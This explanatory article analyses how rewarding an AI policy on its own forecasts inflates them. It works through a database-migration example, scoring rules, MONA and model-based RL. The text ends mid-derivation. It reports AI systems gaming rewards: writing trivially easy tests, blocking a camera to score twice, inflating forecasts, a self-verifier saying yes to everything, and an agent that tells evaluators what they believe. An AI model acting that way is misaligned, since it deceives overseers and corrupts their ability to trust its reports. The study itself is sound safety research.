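# Optimism bias from rewarding an AI policy on its own consequence forecasts

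## Background: when an AI system's forecast helps decide its grade

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts, an evaluator gives the action a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Usually the reward depends on what the action achieved. Sometimes the results would take too long to observe, so the reward may instead depend on a forecast of them, possibly one made by the system being trained. That system can then increase its reward either by acting better or by forecasting more favourable results for the same actions.

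Optimism bias is the average amount by which forecasts of the results of the system's own actions exceed the actual results. One part, trained inflation, comes from basing the system's reward on the forecast and can arise without any intent to deceive. Another part, the selection effect, arises because actions whose forecasts are too high are chosen more often.

### Why an evaluator would grade on a forecast

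The simplest reason to grade an AI system partly on its own forecasts is that the real consequences can take too long to appear. A software change can fail three months after an engineer approves it, and a training run that grades thousands of proposals a day cannot wait that long to grade each one.

Outcomes can also be expensive to check, even after a task is over. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that desktop tasks rarely produce an explicit, machine-readable sign of success, so many training pipelines rely on people to check the final screen, which is slow and expensive. Some outcomes can't be observed. If the evaluator rejects a proposal, nobody learns what it would have done.

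Another good reason to forecast an edit's consequences before making it is that a bad edit can irreversibly corrupt a code repository before any feedback arrives, as Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ANTE*, a method for training coding agents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds a use for forecasts during the task. A controller can use an estimate of whether the current attempt will succeed to decide whether to let the agent continue, have it check its surroundings, or call in a human.

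Forecasting consequences differs from judging finished work. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between scoring the evidence from an observed episode and predicting outcomes not yet observed. Much of the experimental evidence on AI systems that grade themselves concerns finished work, so it applies to forecasts only by analogy.

### The loop, with an example

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's software proposes a database migration, which would move the company's data to a new database system. The main worry is an outage in the following 90 days. Training on forecasts then works as follows.

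1. The policy, which is the trained system that chooses the action, proposes a migration plan.
2. A forecaster states the plan's consequences, here as a probability: 0.80 that no outage occurs within 90 days.
3. The evaluator, a person or another model, grades the plan in the light of that forecast. The grade rises with the probability.
4. The training software turns the grade into a reward.
5. The reward updates weights.

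Here $a$ is the plan, $q$ is the forecast probability, and $y$ is the realized outcome, which is 1 if the 90 days pass without an outage and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, the reward is $r = q$. A real evaluator would also consider the plan's price and the quality of the code, but the problem arises as long as the grade rises with $q$. The optimism bias is the average of $q - y$ over many migrations. A single migration cannot reveal the bias, because $y$ is always 0 or 1 and a forecast of 0.80 differs from both. If forecasts average 0.80 and 70 of 100 migrations have no outage in their 90 days, the bias is 0.10.

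The realized outcome $y$ appears in none of the five steps. It arrives three months later, and by then the update is long done.

### Which weights the update reaches

The standard tool for step 5 is the policy gradient. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces it to a product of two things, a direction and a score:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

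Here $\theta$ is the weights, $s$ is the situation (the request to migrate the database), and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy produces output $a$ in that situation. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make $a$ more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how good the output was relative to the average. Suppose the agent drafts four plans for the same request, with rewards of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The average is 0.75, so the update makes the last plan more likely (advantage +0.15) and the first less likely (advantage −0.15).

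A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the log-probability of the whole output is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The same advantage therefore multiplies the log-probability of every token that counts toward the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes. In loss masking, programmers exclude chosen tokens from the loss with a mask, a row of ones and zeros that has a zero for each excluded token.

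How the reward can change the forecast depends on which model makes it. In the simplest arrangement, one model is both the policy and the forecaster. It writes its plan and then, in the same output, the line with the 0.80 forecast. Unless someone masks the forecast's digits, the reward acts on them exactly as it acts on the plan. In this setup, called joint training, one reward updates the policy and the forecaster together, and it can rise through better actions or more optimistic forecasts.

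Ge and colleagues built a working system that uses a single model in both roles, though with a different training signal. Before each command, their coding agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation, a forecast of whether the tests will pass and the command will exit cleanly, and a decision on whether to trust that forecast. The policy gradient trains the reasoning, decision and action tokens. Only a separate loss, which compares the forecast with what the command did, trains the forecast tokens. The summary tokens receive no training signal in this stage because nothing checks the summary. They can train the forecast this way because running the command shows right away whether the forecast was correct, which is not the case for the database agent.

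Even when the forecast tokens are masked, the same weights produce both plans and forecasts, so an update that changes how the model writes plans may also change how it writes forecasts. This side effect is called spillover. It can also occur when two partly separate models share their lower layers, or when one model answers a second prompt in the role of forecaster, because the update still changes the shared weights.

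If the policy and the forecaster are entirely separate models, updating the policy does not change the forecaster's weights. Those weights change only if someone also trains the forecaster, and training it on the evaluator's reward amounts to joint training. Even when the forecaster's weights are fixed, its forecasts depend on the plan, so the policy can learn to write plans that receive high forecasts.

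If the forecaster is a neural network whose numerical output feeds straight into the reward, the training software can also compute how each of the forecaster's weights affects $q$ and adjust them all to raise $q$. A stop-gradient prevents this because it makes the software treat $q$ as a constant when computing derivatives. The forecast still enters the reward as 0.80, but its derivative counts as zero, so no update reaches the forecaster's weights through that number.

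### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, of all the migrations to which it gives a 0.80 chance of finishing without an outage, about 80 in 100 do. A calibrated forecaster can still be no help in choosing between two plans. If 80% of all migrations succeed, a forecaster that always answers 0.80 is perfectly calibrated but gives both plans the same probability.

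To grade a single forecast, one needs a scoring rule, a function that takes the stated probability and the outcome and returns a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, or, for a forecaster that does not know it, its honest belief. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the best-known example, the Brier score, which is the squared distance between forecast and outcome:

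$$S(q, y) = (y - q)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.80 scores $(1 - 0.80)^2 = 0.04$ if no outage occurs and $(0 - 0.80)^2 = 0.64$ if one does. To see why the rule is proper, suppose the true probability of no outage is 0.70. Stating 0.70 gives an expected score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. Stating 0.90 gives $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$, which is worse by 0.04, the square of the 0.20 exaggeration. Under the loop's reward $r = q$, by contrast, a forecast of 0.90 gets 0.20 more reward than a forecast of 0.70, whether or not an outage occurs.

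### Overconfidence and misreporting

Language models overrate their own work even when no reward depends on the estimate. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen frontier models long engineering tasks, then asked each to forecast, from the log of its run, how its work would score on hidden test cases. All fourteen guessed too high, by an average of 21 points out of 100, and their 80% confidence ranges contained the true score in only 55% of runs. The most overconfident agent in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent, predicted success 77% of the time and succeeded 22% of the time. Every model in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also overestimated its success rate on 1,140 short Python tasks when asked before attempting them.

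These are estimates of a model's own success at a task, not forecasts of later consequences, and the researchers asked for them without rewarding them, so the inflation is ordinary overconfidence. Trained inflation is the additional inflation caused by rewarding the forecast. A high forecast looks the same from either cause, so separating them requires comparing training with and without that reward. Reinforcement learning can also worsen calibration when confidence isn't rewarded. Damani and colleagues trained a model only on whether its answers to trivia-style questions were correct, and its average calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) on six other datasets rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

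Deliberate misreporting requires a system to have a more accurate answer available and give a different one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that does this, the "evaluation simulator", which answers with whatever the evaluator believes to be true instead of what is true. Trained inflation, by contrast, can shift the forecast itself, leaving no more accurate forecast to uncover.

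### MONA, a design that rewards on foresight

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed rewarding an agent on predicted consequences as a safety measure. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, aims to prevent a kind of cheating in which an agent sets something up in one step and collects the reward in a later one. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward when the code passed those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so easy that almost any code would pass.

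MONA cuts the link between the steps. Each action earns credit only for its own immediate reward $r^I$ plus an approval reward $r^A$, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_\pi \left( r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \right)$$

MONA does not credit earlier actions with later rewards, so all the long-range planning has to come from the overseer's foresight. In the programming task, the MONA-trained model earned less measured reward than the comparison model, but its code did better on held-out tests. For the database agent, $r^A$ would be the overseer's own judgment of whether the migration will keep working for 90 days.

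In MONA, approval must not depend on what the action actually led to. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on actual results in another task, the multi-step cheating came back. So MONA relies on forecasts, and the overseer is responsible for their quality. Random error seems tolerable up to a point. In a small grid game, agents could still learn the intended behaviour from fairly noisy foresight, though they then needed to optimize over more steps. But forecasts that training can push upward are biased in the agent's favour, unlike random noise.

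*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up, tested approval from a learned model. It started from the published data for the same grid game, in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. Ordinary training ended with cheating in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with ideal approval ended with no cheating and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With approval from a trained classifier, the best run also showed no cheating, but the intended behaviour fell to 11.9%. The runs were tiny pilots (1,536 training steps for that one, against about a million in the original), and Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, so they are little evidence of whether a learned approver would work reliably under optimisation pressure.

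Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent keeps an incentive to influence the source of its approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. In a podcast interview with co-author David Lindner, Daniel Filan raised an objection, which he traced to Richard Ngo, that an overseer who imagines a plan's consequences can misjudge them and reward a bad plan. Lindner granted that this could happen but thought training was unlikely to find such plans, since the early steps of most schemes look odd to a human. He conceded that the risk grows when the approval comes from a good predictor of results, such as a prediction market, that ignores how the results come about. Farquhar and colleagues recommend against training present-day systems with MONA because they judged that the risks it guards against were still limited.

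Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval. These range from having the overseer predict how they would finish the task themselves to having the overseer wait for the real outcome, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. None of the six has the agent in training make the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues do allow the agent to explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer decides, but they warn that this can make cheating within a single step more likely. If the database agent's explanation includes the figure 0.80 and the overseer adopts it, the agent is being graded on its own forecast.

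## How a shared reward pushes forecasts upward

When the database agent writes its migration plan $a$ and its forecast $q$ in one output, the log-probability of that output is the sum of a part for the plan and a part for the forecast. The policy gradient therefore splits into two terms:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q \mid s, a)$$

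The plan term changes how likely the model is to write this plan, and the forecast term changes how likely it is to attach this forecast to the plan. The same advantage $A$ multiplies both terms. If the reward is $r = q$, the realized outcome appears in neither term.

If the agent writes the same plan four times, with forecasts of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the advantages are again −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. The plan term cancels because its gradient is the same each time and the advantages add up to zero. Each forecast has its own gradient, so the forecast term remains, and the update shifts probability from the lower forecasts to the higher ones.

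A toy model illustrates the size of the shift. It can write only those four numbers and starts with a 25% chance of each. It has one adjustable score per number and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. One update with a deliberately large step size of 10 raises the chance of writing 0.90 to 35% and cuts the chance of writing 0.60 to 17%. The average forecast rises from 0.75 to 0.78, though the plan and its chance of an outage have not changed.

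The reward pushes forecasts upward only if they vary. If a model always wrote 0.80, the update would have nothing to reinforce, but language models sample their outputs, so their numbers usually vary. The push also ends once every forecast has reached the top of the scale, because good and bad plans then receive the same reward and all the advantages are zero.

In real training the plans vary too. Suppose plan A has a true 0.70 chance of avoiding an outage and gets a forecast of 0.90, while plan B has a true chance of 0.85 and gets a forecast of 0.80. The average reward is 0.85, so A has an advantage of +0.05 and B of −0.05. The plan term makes the model more likely to write plan A, the worse plan. This is the selection effect, and it would occur even if training did not change the forecaster. The forecast term makes the model more likely to overrate plan A when it writes that plan, which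 is trained inflation.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which limits the upward push on forecasts without removing it. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty. The starting model's probability of each output is multiplied by $e^{r/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. For a fixed plan and $r = q$, each forecast's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{q/\kappa}$, which is larger for higher forecasts at any finite $\kappa$. In the toy model with $\kappa = 0.1$, the chance of forecasting 0.90 ends at 64% and the average forecast at 0.85.

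### How large the bias gets when accuracy also counts

An obvious fix is to penalize inaccurate forecasts. Suppose for the moment that outcomes do arrive in time, and that the evaluator subtracts a multiple of the Brier score:

$$r = \alpha q - \beta (q - y)^2$$

The weight $\alpha$ is how strongly the grade rises with a favourable forecast, and $\beta$ is the weight on accuracy. Write $p$ for the true probability that no outage occurs. Averaged over outcomes, the reward is

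$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \alpha q - \beta (q - p)^2 - \beta p (1 - p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast. (It does depend on the plan, so an accuracy penalty can also distort the choice of action.) Setting the derivative with respect to $q$, which is $\alpha - 2\beta(q - p)$, to zero gives the forecast that earns the most reward:

$$q^* = p + \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

with a cap at 1, since $q$ is a probability.

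This calculation is an illustration, not a model of any particular training run. It assumes that the grade rises in a straight line with the forecast, that the forecaster knows $p$, and that training actually finds the optimum. With $\alpha = 1$, the best forecasts for two plans are:

| Accuracy weight $\beta$ | Best forecast if $p = 0.50$ | Best forecast if $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
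| 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

With $\beta = 5$ and $p = 0.50$, an accurate forecast of 0.50 earns an average reward of −0.75, a forecast of 0.60 earns −0.70, and a forecast of 0.70 earns −0.75. Raising the forecast from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.10 to the average reward because the forecast is more favourable, and subtracts $5 \times 0.10^2 = 0.05$ because it is less accurate.

No finite accuracy weight $\beta$ removes the bias completely. Exaggerating a forecast by $e$ adds $\alpha e$ to the expected reward and subtracts a penalty of $\beta e^2$. Halving the exaggeration halves the gain but quarters the penalty, so a small enough exaggeration always raises the expected reward, as long as $\alpha$ is above zero and the true probability leaves room to exaggerate. Exaggerations between zero and $\alpha/\beta$ have this effect, and raising $\beta$ only narrows that range.

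Below the cap, the bias is the same for every plan, so the forecasts still rank the plans correctly, and an evaluator who knew $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could subtract the excess. At the cap, the forecasts no longer distinguish between plans. With $\beta = 5$, plans with true chances of 0.91 and 0.99 both get a forecast of 1.00. Subtracting the excess is also hard in practice. When the evaluator is a person or a language model, nobody sets $\alpha$ explicitly, and its value is however much a favourable forecast sways the grade. Training may also stop well before the optimum that the formula assumes. And if the model's own estimate is higher than $p$, the formula adds the excess to that estimate rather than to $p$.

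Other proper scoring rules have the same problem. The logarithmic score rewards a forecaster with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With that score in place of the Brier penalty, the best forecast satisfies

$$q^* = p + \frac{\alpha}{\beta} \, q^* (1 - q^*)$$

For $p = 0.50$ and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, this gives a forecast of about 0.71. The forecast exceeds the true probability but never reaches 1, because the penalty for a miss grows without limit as the forecast approaches 1. A proper scoring rule makes the true probability the best forecast only when nothing else in the reward depends on the forecast.

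The accuracy penalty can be computed only when the outcome $y$ is known. If evaluators can check a randomly chosen fraction $\rho$ of the forecasts, the average penalty is multiplied by $\rho$ while the reward for favourable forecasts stays the same, so the bias becomes $\alpha / (2\rho\beta)$. Checking one forecast in ten with $\beta = 5$ gives a bias of 1.0, enough to push every forecast to the cap. Reducing the bias to 0.10 would take $\beta = 50$. If no outcomes are available during training, as with the database agent, there is no accuracy penalty, and the forecast that maximises reward is 1.00 for every plan.

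### Forecasts of whole sequences of events

A consequence forecast can also describe a sequence of events, such as the data copy finishing, the new database taking over, and traffic rising on Monday. The closest theory for such forecasts comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a simulator of its environment and practises inside it. The simulator, or dynamics model, is the forecaster. These systems mostly play games or move simulated robots, and they predict the next moment rather than an outage months away, but the mathematics of a shared reward still applies.

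The bias first appeared in work that treats planning as inference. This method assumes that a task went well, then infers which actions probably led to that result. It works when actions fully determine results, but when chance plays a part, assuming success also changes the inferred probabilities of the chance events. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this "optimism bias" and gives the example of a lottery, where assuming a win shouldn't change the probabilities a planner assigns to the draw.

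Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows what this does to the value of an action. Ordinarily the value is the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that might follow. Under exact inference it becomes

$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\exp V(s')\right]$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state $s'$. The exponential lets the best possible outcome dominate. Take a gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. Its average value is 0.1, but the formula gives $\log(0.99 + 0.01\,e^{10}) \approx 5.4$, so an agent that follows it would turn down a certain 5 for the gamble.

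*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the error to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics. The usual correction is to hold the probabilities of chance events at their true values and let inference adjust only the actions. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) still lists "optimistic inference" as a known challenge for planning methods of this kind.

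In *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020) deliberately let the dynamics model differ from the true dynamics. Their method, VMBPO, trains both the policy and the dynamics model on a single objective, which penalizes the model for departing from the true dynamics. They wanted the policy to learn mostly from simulated experience because real experience is hard to collect. The model that maximizes their objective multiplies the true probability of each next state by the exponential of that state's value, then rescales the results to sum to one.

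Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, gave a similar result for whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. Let $p(\tau)$ be the true probability of trajectory $\tau$ under the current policy, and $R(\tau)$ its total reward, which must be positive. The model that maximizes their joint objective is

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau) R(\tau)}{\int p(\tau') R(\tau') \, d\tau'}$$

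The model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its true probability times its reward. The proof covers a more elaborate version of the objective, with a learned weight for each time step. For a single step with two outcomes, the simple version gives the same answer.

Suppose a plan leads to a reward of 4 or a reward of 1 with even odds. Multiplying each probability by its reward gives $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ and $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. The jointly trained forecast of the good outcome is therefore $2 / 2.5 = 0.8$, although the true probability is 0.5. That forecast implies an average reward of 3.4, when the true average is 2.5. VMBPO's exponential weighting, with its temperature set to 1, would raise the forecast to about 0.95.

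The distortion depends on how much the rewards for the possible outcomes differ. Under the *Mismatched No More* formula, rewards of 4 and 3 would give a forecast of 0.57 instead of 0.8. If all outcomes are equally good, or only one can happen, joint training doesn't distort the forecast. So forecasts are least accurate when the outcome is uncertain and the rewards differ widely, which is also when an evaluator most needs them.

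### Correcting the score of an optimistic model

Eysenbach and colleagues kept the optimistic model but replaced the reward with its logarithm plus $\log(p/q)$, where $p$ is an event's true probability and $q$ is the probability the model gives it. When the model overestimates the probability of a lucky event, $p/q$ is below 1 and its logarithm is negative, so the policy loses reward for relying on that event.

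The correction works because of a standard inequality. For a single step,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_p[R] = \log \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p}{q} R\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log R + \log \frac{p}{q}\right]$$

The equality reweights the model's samples by $p/q$ so that they represent the real world. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The right-hand side is the corrected score, so the corrected score never exceeds the logarithm of the true average reward, whatever model produced the samples.

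The table below shows the results for the two-outcome case, where the true average reward is 2.5. The last column gives the corrected score converted back from logarithms.

| Forecast of the good outcome | Reward expected at face value | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 3.40 | 2.50 |
| 0.95 | 3.85 | 2.28 |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

When forecasts are taken at face value, a rosier one always scores higher. The corrected score peaks at a forecast of 0.80, where it equals the true average. This stops the score from overstating how good the plan is, but a forecast of 0.80 still scores higher than one of 0.50. The correction doesn't make the forecast accurate, so an evaluator who read the 0.80 as a probability would still be misled.

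VMBPO doesn't take the logarithm of the reward, and Eysenbach and colleagues show that this makes its objective an upper bound on the true average reward. The objective is roughly the average plus a bonus for variance, so a policy can raise its score by taking risks. In the same two-outcome case, the objective is $\log\left((e^4 + e^1)/2\right) \approx 3.36$, while the true average is 2.5.

They tested this in a three-state problem. One state had slightly higher rewards, but "wind" blew the agent out of it half the time, so the agent could earn more by going to the other state. Their own method learned to do that, while VMBPO learned to go to the windy state and earned less.

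In a 10 × 10 grid world, where random noise moves the agent to neighbouring squares in every direction equally, the learned model predicted that the noise would tend to move the agent toward the goal. The policy trained with this model learned faster than one trained with a perfect model of the grid, even when evaluated under the true dynamics. On a simulated robot task, a trained model predicted that a puck would slide toward the robot's gripper before the gripper had touched it. On another, the model overestimated how likely a running robot was to stay upright after tripping. These errors may have helped the robots explore, but they made the model's forecasts, such as where the puck would go, unreliable.

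The correction is also hard to apply in practice because nobody knows the true probabilities $p$. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate $p/q$ with a classifier, a separate network trained to tell real events from simulated ones, and the guarantee holds only if that classifier is as good as possible. On the robot tasks, the correction discouraged exploration and hurt performance, so they dropped it from the policy's reward there. The classifier also has to be trained on real events, which for the database agent would be migrations whose 90 days had already passed.

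### Optimism as a deliberate tool for exploration

Optimism can speed up learning, as it did in the grid world. Some researchers add it on purpose, because an agent that fits its model only to its own experience tends to be too pessimistic.

An agent can keep underestimating an option because it has stopped trying it. Suppose the database agent can migrate all at once, which succeeds 70% of the time, or in stages, which succeeds 90% of the time. After a few unlucky attempts, it estimates that the staged approach succeeds only 60% of the time. From then on it migrates all at once, learns that this succeeds 70% of the time, and never collects the data that would correct its estimate for the staged approach. An overestimate would not last, because the agent would try the overrated approach, see the outages and lower its estimate.

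Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, trace the remedy to Kumar and Becker, who in 1982 proposed a bias in the opposite direction. The learner picks the model that best balances fit to the data against how much reward the model promises. With $q$ for a candidate model and $t$ for the number of steps so far, one version of the rule is

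$$q_t \in \operatorname{argmax}_q \left\{ \alpha(t) \max_\pi J(q, \pi) + \frac{1}{t} \sum \log q(s' \mid s, a) \right\}$$

$J(q, \pi)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ would earn if the model were true. The sum runs over the transitions the agent has observed, so it measures how well the model fits experience. The rule has the same two parts as the reward with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ above, one that favours optimistic predictions and one that favours accurate ones. Here, though, the weight on optimism must shrink to zero over time, so that fit to the data eventually outweighs it. It must also shrink more slowly than $1/t$, so that the agent doesn't settle too early on a mediocre policy.

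For problems small enough to list every state and action, Mete and colleagues proved that the method's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows only logarithmically with time. Optimism can make a worse policy score above the best one at first, but their proof shows that it loses its lead once the agent has tried that policy's actions often enough in every state. More weight on optimism means more tries are needed.

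Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, brought the idea to large neural networks. A world model is a learned simulator in which an agent practises. Two existing systems, DreamerV3 and STORM, train the simulator only to match real experience and train the policy on imagined episodes inside it. The new method keeps all of that and adds one more loss for the simulator, computed on the imagined episodes:

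$$\mathcal{L}^{opt} = -\alpha(t) \sum_\ell A_\ell \log q_\phi(s_{\ell+1} \mid s_\ell, a_\ell) - \eta \sum_\ell H_\ell$$

Here $\phi$ is the simulator's weights, $A_\ell$ is the advantage at step $\ell$, and $H_\ell$ is the entropy, or spread, of the simulator's prediction. The entropy term, weighted by $\eta$, helps keep the predictions from collapsing onto a single outcome. The term containing $A_\ell$ is the forecast term of the policy gradient, with a predicted next state in place of a written probability. When an imagined episode goes better than expected, the update makes the policy more likely to repeat its actions and the simulator more likely to predict the same lucky next states.

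This is deliberate joint training, but only a very small amount of it. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.0001 throughout, while the ordinary loss kept fitting the simulator to real data. When they raised $\alpha$ to 0.1 in a sensitivity test, performance dropped sharply.

The headline result comes from Atari100K, a set of 26 video games with about two hours of play allowed for each. Optimistic DreamerV3 averaged 152.68% of human performance, against 97.45% for the original. That average is misleading, because recalculating it from the individual game scores shows that two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for nearly 54 of the 55 points of improvement. In Krull, the average score rose from 8,320 to 16,816 while the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few very high-scoring runs must have produced the gain. The optimistic version had the higher average in 14 of the 26 games,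 the lower in 11, and tied in one. The corresponding change to STORM raised its overall score only from 75.90% to 80.68%.

The evidence is more convincing for tasks with rare rewards, where exploration matters most. In Acrobot Swingup Sparse, a simulated balancing task, the average score rose from 8.4 to 34.6 when the agent received measurements of its joints and from 14.2 to 38.6 when it received images. In Cartpole Swingup Sparse, another balancing task, it rose from 664 to 747 with measurements. Optimism didn't help in Freeway, an Atari game with rare rewards, where Optimistic DreamerV3 still scored zero. These task scores show that a little optimism can help an agent find rewards, but they don't measure how far the simulator's predictions drifted from reality.

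### Why delayed or unseen outcomes remove the safeguard

Deliberate optimism is harmless in the long run only if the agent tries the action it overrates, sees the result, and uses it to correct its model. If any step is missing, the overestimate can last forever.

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which an agent stands near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins and can see what a coin was worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent never pushes the button. It takes the nearby small coin, can't see what it was worth, and so has no reason to lower its estimate. It therefore keeps taking the small coin in later rounds. If the agent could always see its rewards, it would quickly learn that the small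 coin was worth less than it had estimated and go looking for the large one.

The database agent is in a worse position than the agent in the corridor. An outcome takes 90 days to arrive, so a training run that updated every ten minutes would make 12,960 updates before any forecast could be checked against an outcome. The first outcomes would be for plans from an early version of the policy, which might have little in common with the plans it was writing by then. Rejected plans would never produce outcomes, and many training runs grade proposals without carrying any of them out. Even a complete record of outcomes would not correct the forecasts unless someone added a loss that trained them on it.

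Cen and colleagues apply reward-biased estimation to language models that learn from human preferences. Their method favours higher reward estimates when people can keep judging the model's new answers, and lower ones when the dataset is fixed. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the same rule. Grading plans on forecasts without ever seeing the outcomes resembles the fixed dataset, so by this reasoning the forecasts should be biased low, but joint training pushes them up.

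Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, apply pessimism to rewards that the agent can never observe. Optimistic algorithms commonly add a bonus of $c/\sqrt{N}$ to an action's estimated reward, where $c$ is a constant and $N$ is the number of times the agent has observed that reward. If the reward can't be observed, the bonus never shrinks and the agent keeps seeking out the action. Their algorithm instead treats any reward it has never observed as the worst possible. A second exploration routine has the agent first try to observe every reward it can, because otherwise the pessimism would make it avoid actions whose rewards are observable but hard to observe. The method outperformed an earlier algorithm on four dozen benchmark problems.

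An agent that assumes the worst can reject good options. In one example, an agent must choose between a known pile of gold and a door with either a snake or a more valuable treasure behind it. The agent can never see what was behind the door, so it assumes the snake and takes the gold, even when the treasure was there. A migration agent built the same way would mark down every plan of a type with no 90-day record yet, including the good ones.

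## What experiments show when one model acts and judges

In the experiments closest to the database agent's situation, a language model's reward depends on its own judgments of answers it has written. The model can read the finished answer before judging it, while the database agent has to forecast the 90 days after a migration before they happen. But in both cases the same weights produce the work and the number that sets its reward, so the reward can rise while the work stays the same or gets worse.

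Other experiments measure optimism bias directly by comparing agents' predictions of their own success with the results. But in most of them, no reward depended on the prediction, so they can't show how much bias such a reward would add.

### A model that graded its own answers

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a small language model from Cohere, to follow detailed instructions. Their 56,339 training prompts contain constraints that a simple program can check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. They wanted a method for tasks that no program can check, so they used a language model as the verifier during training and used the program only to measure the true results.

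Before training, another model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. A prompt for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel" gets one question for each of its three requirements. For each question, the verifier takes the prompt, the answer and the question as input and outputs yes or no. In the simplest version, the reward is the fraction of questions that get a yes, so an answer that appears to meet two of the three requirements earns 2/3.

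In most runs, a larger outside model was the verifier. In the self-verification runs, Command R7B both wrote and judged the answers, using the same weights. Dash and colleagues measured answer quality with IFEval, a public test of 541 prompts with constraints that a program checks. Command R7B scored 73.9% before this training.

When the model judged itself without safeguards, its IFEval score fell to 55.1% by step 400, while the reward it gave itself rose. Dash and colleagues call this failure "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier eventually outputs "yes" for almost every question, whether or not the response meets the requirement.

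A verifier can be lenient without harming training. Each answer's advantage is measured against the average reward for the same prompt, so a bonus that every answer receives cancels out. The outside verifiers were lenient too. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, approved 87% of the requirements that a sample of answers met and 28% of those they failed. Training with it still raised the IFEval score to 84.2%, because good answers earned much more than bad ones. If a verifier approved 99% of met requirements and 95% of failed ones, good and bad answers would earn nearly the same reward, and much of the training would reflect chance differences between verdicts.

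Total collapse, with the verifier approving everything, would not make the answers worse either, because all the advantages would be zero and the answers would stop changing. So the 19-point fall probably happened earlier, while the verdicts still varied but no longer tracked quality well. A penalty for drifting from the starting model could have limited the damage, but the training had none.

### Why the verdicts became unreliable

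Dash and colleagues give two causes. One is "correlated priors", their term for a model bringing the same tendencies to writing and judging. A model that miscounts words, for example, will write answers that exceed the word limit, then miscount again when it checks them. A verifier may therefore do well on a general set of answers but badly on the ones it has to grade, which come from the current policy and change as that policy trains.

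The other cause is "gradient coupling". Let $R_\theta(y)$ be the average reward that a verifier with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$. When the policy $\pi_\theta$ has the same weights, the direction that raises the average reward fastest has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\right]$$

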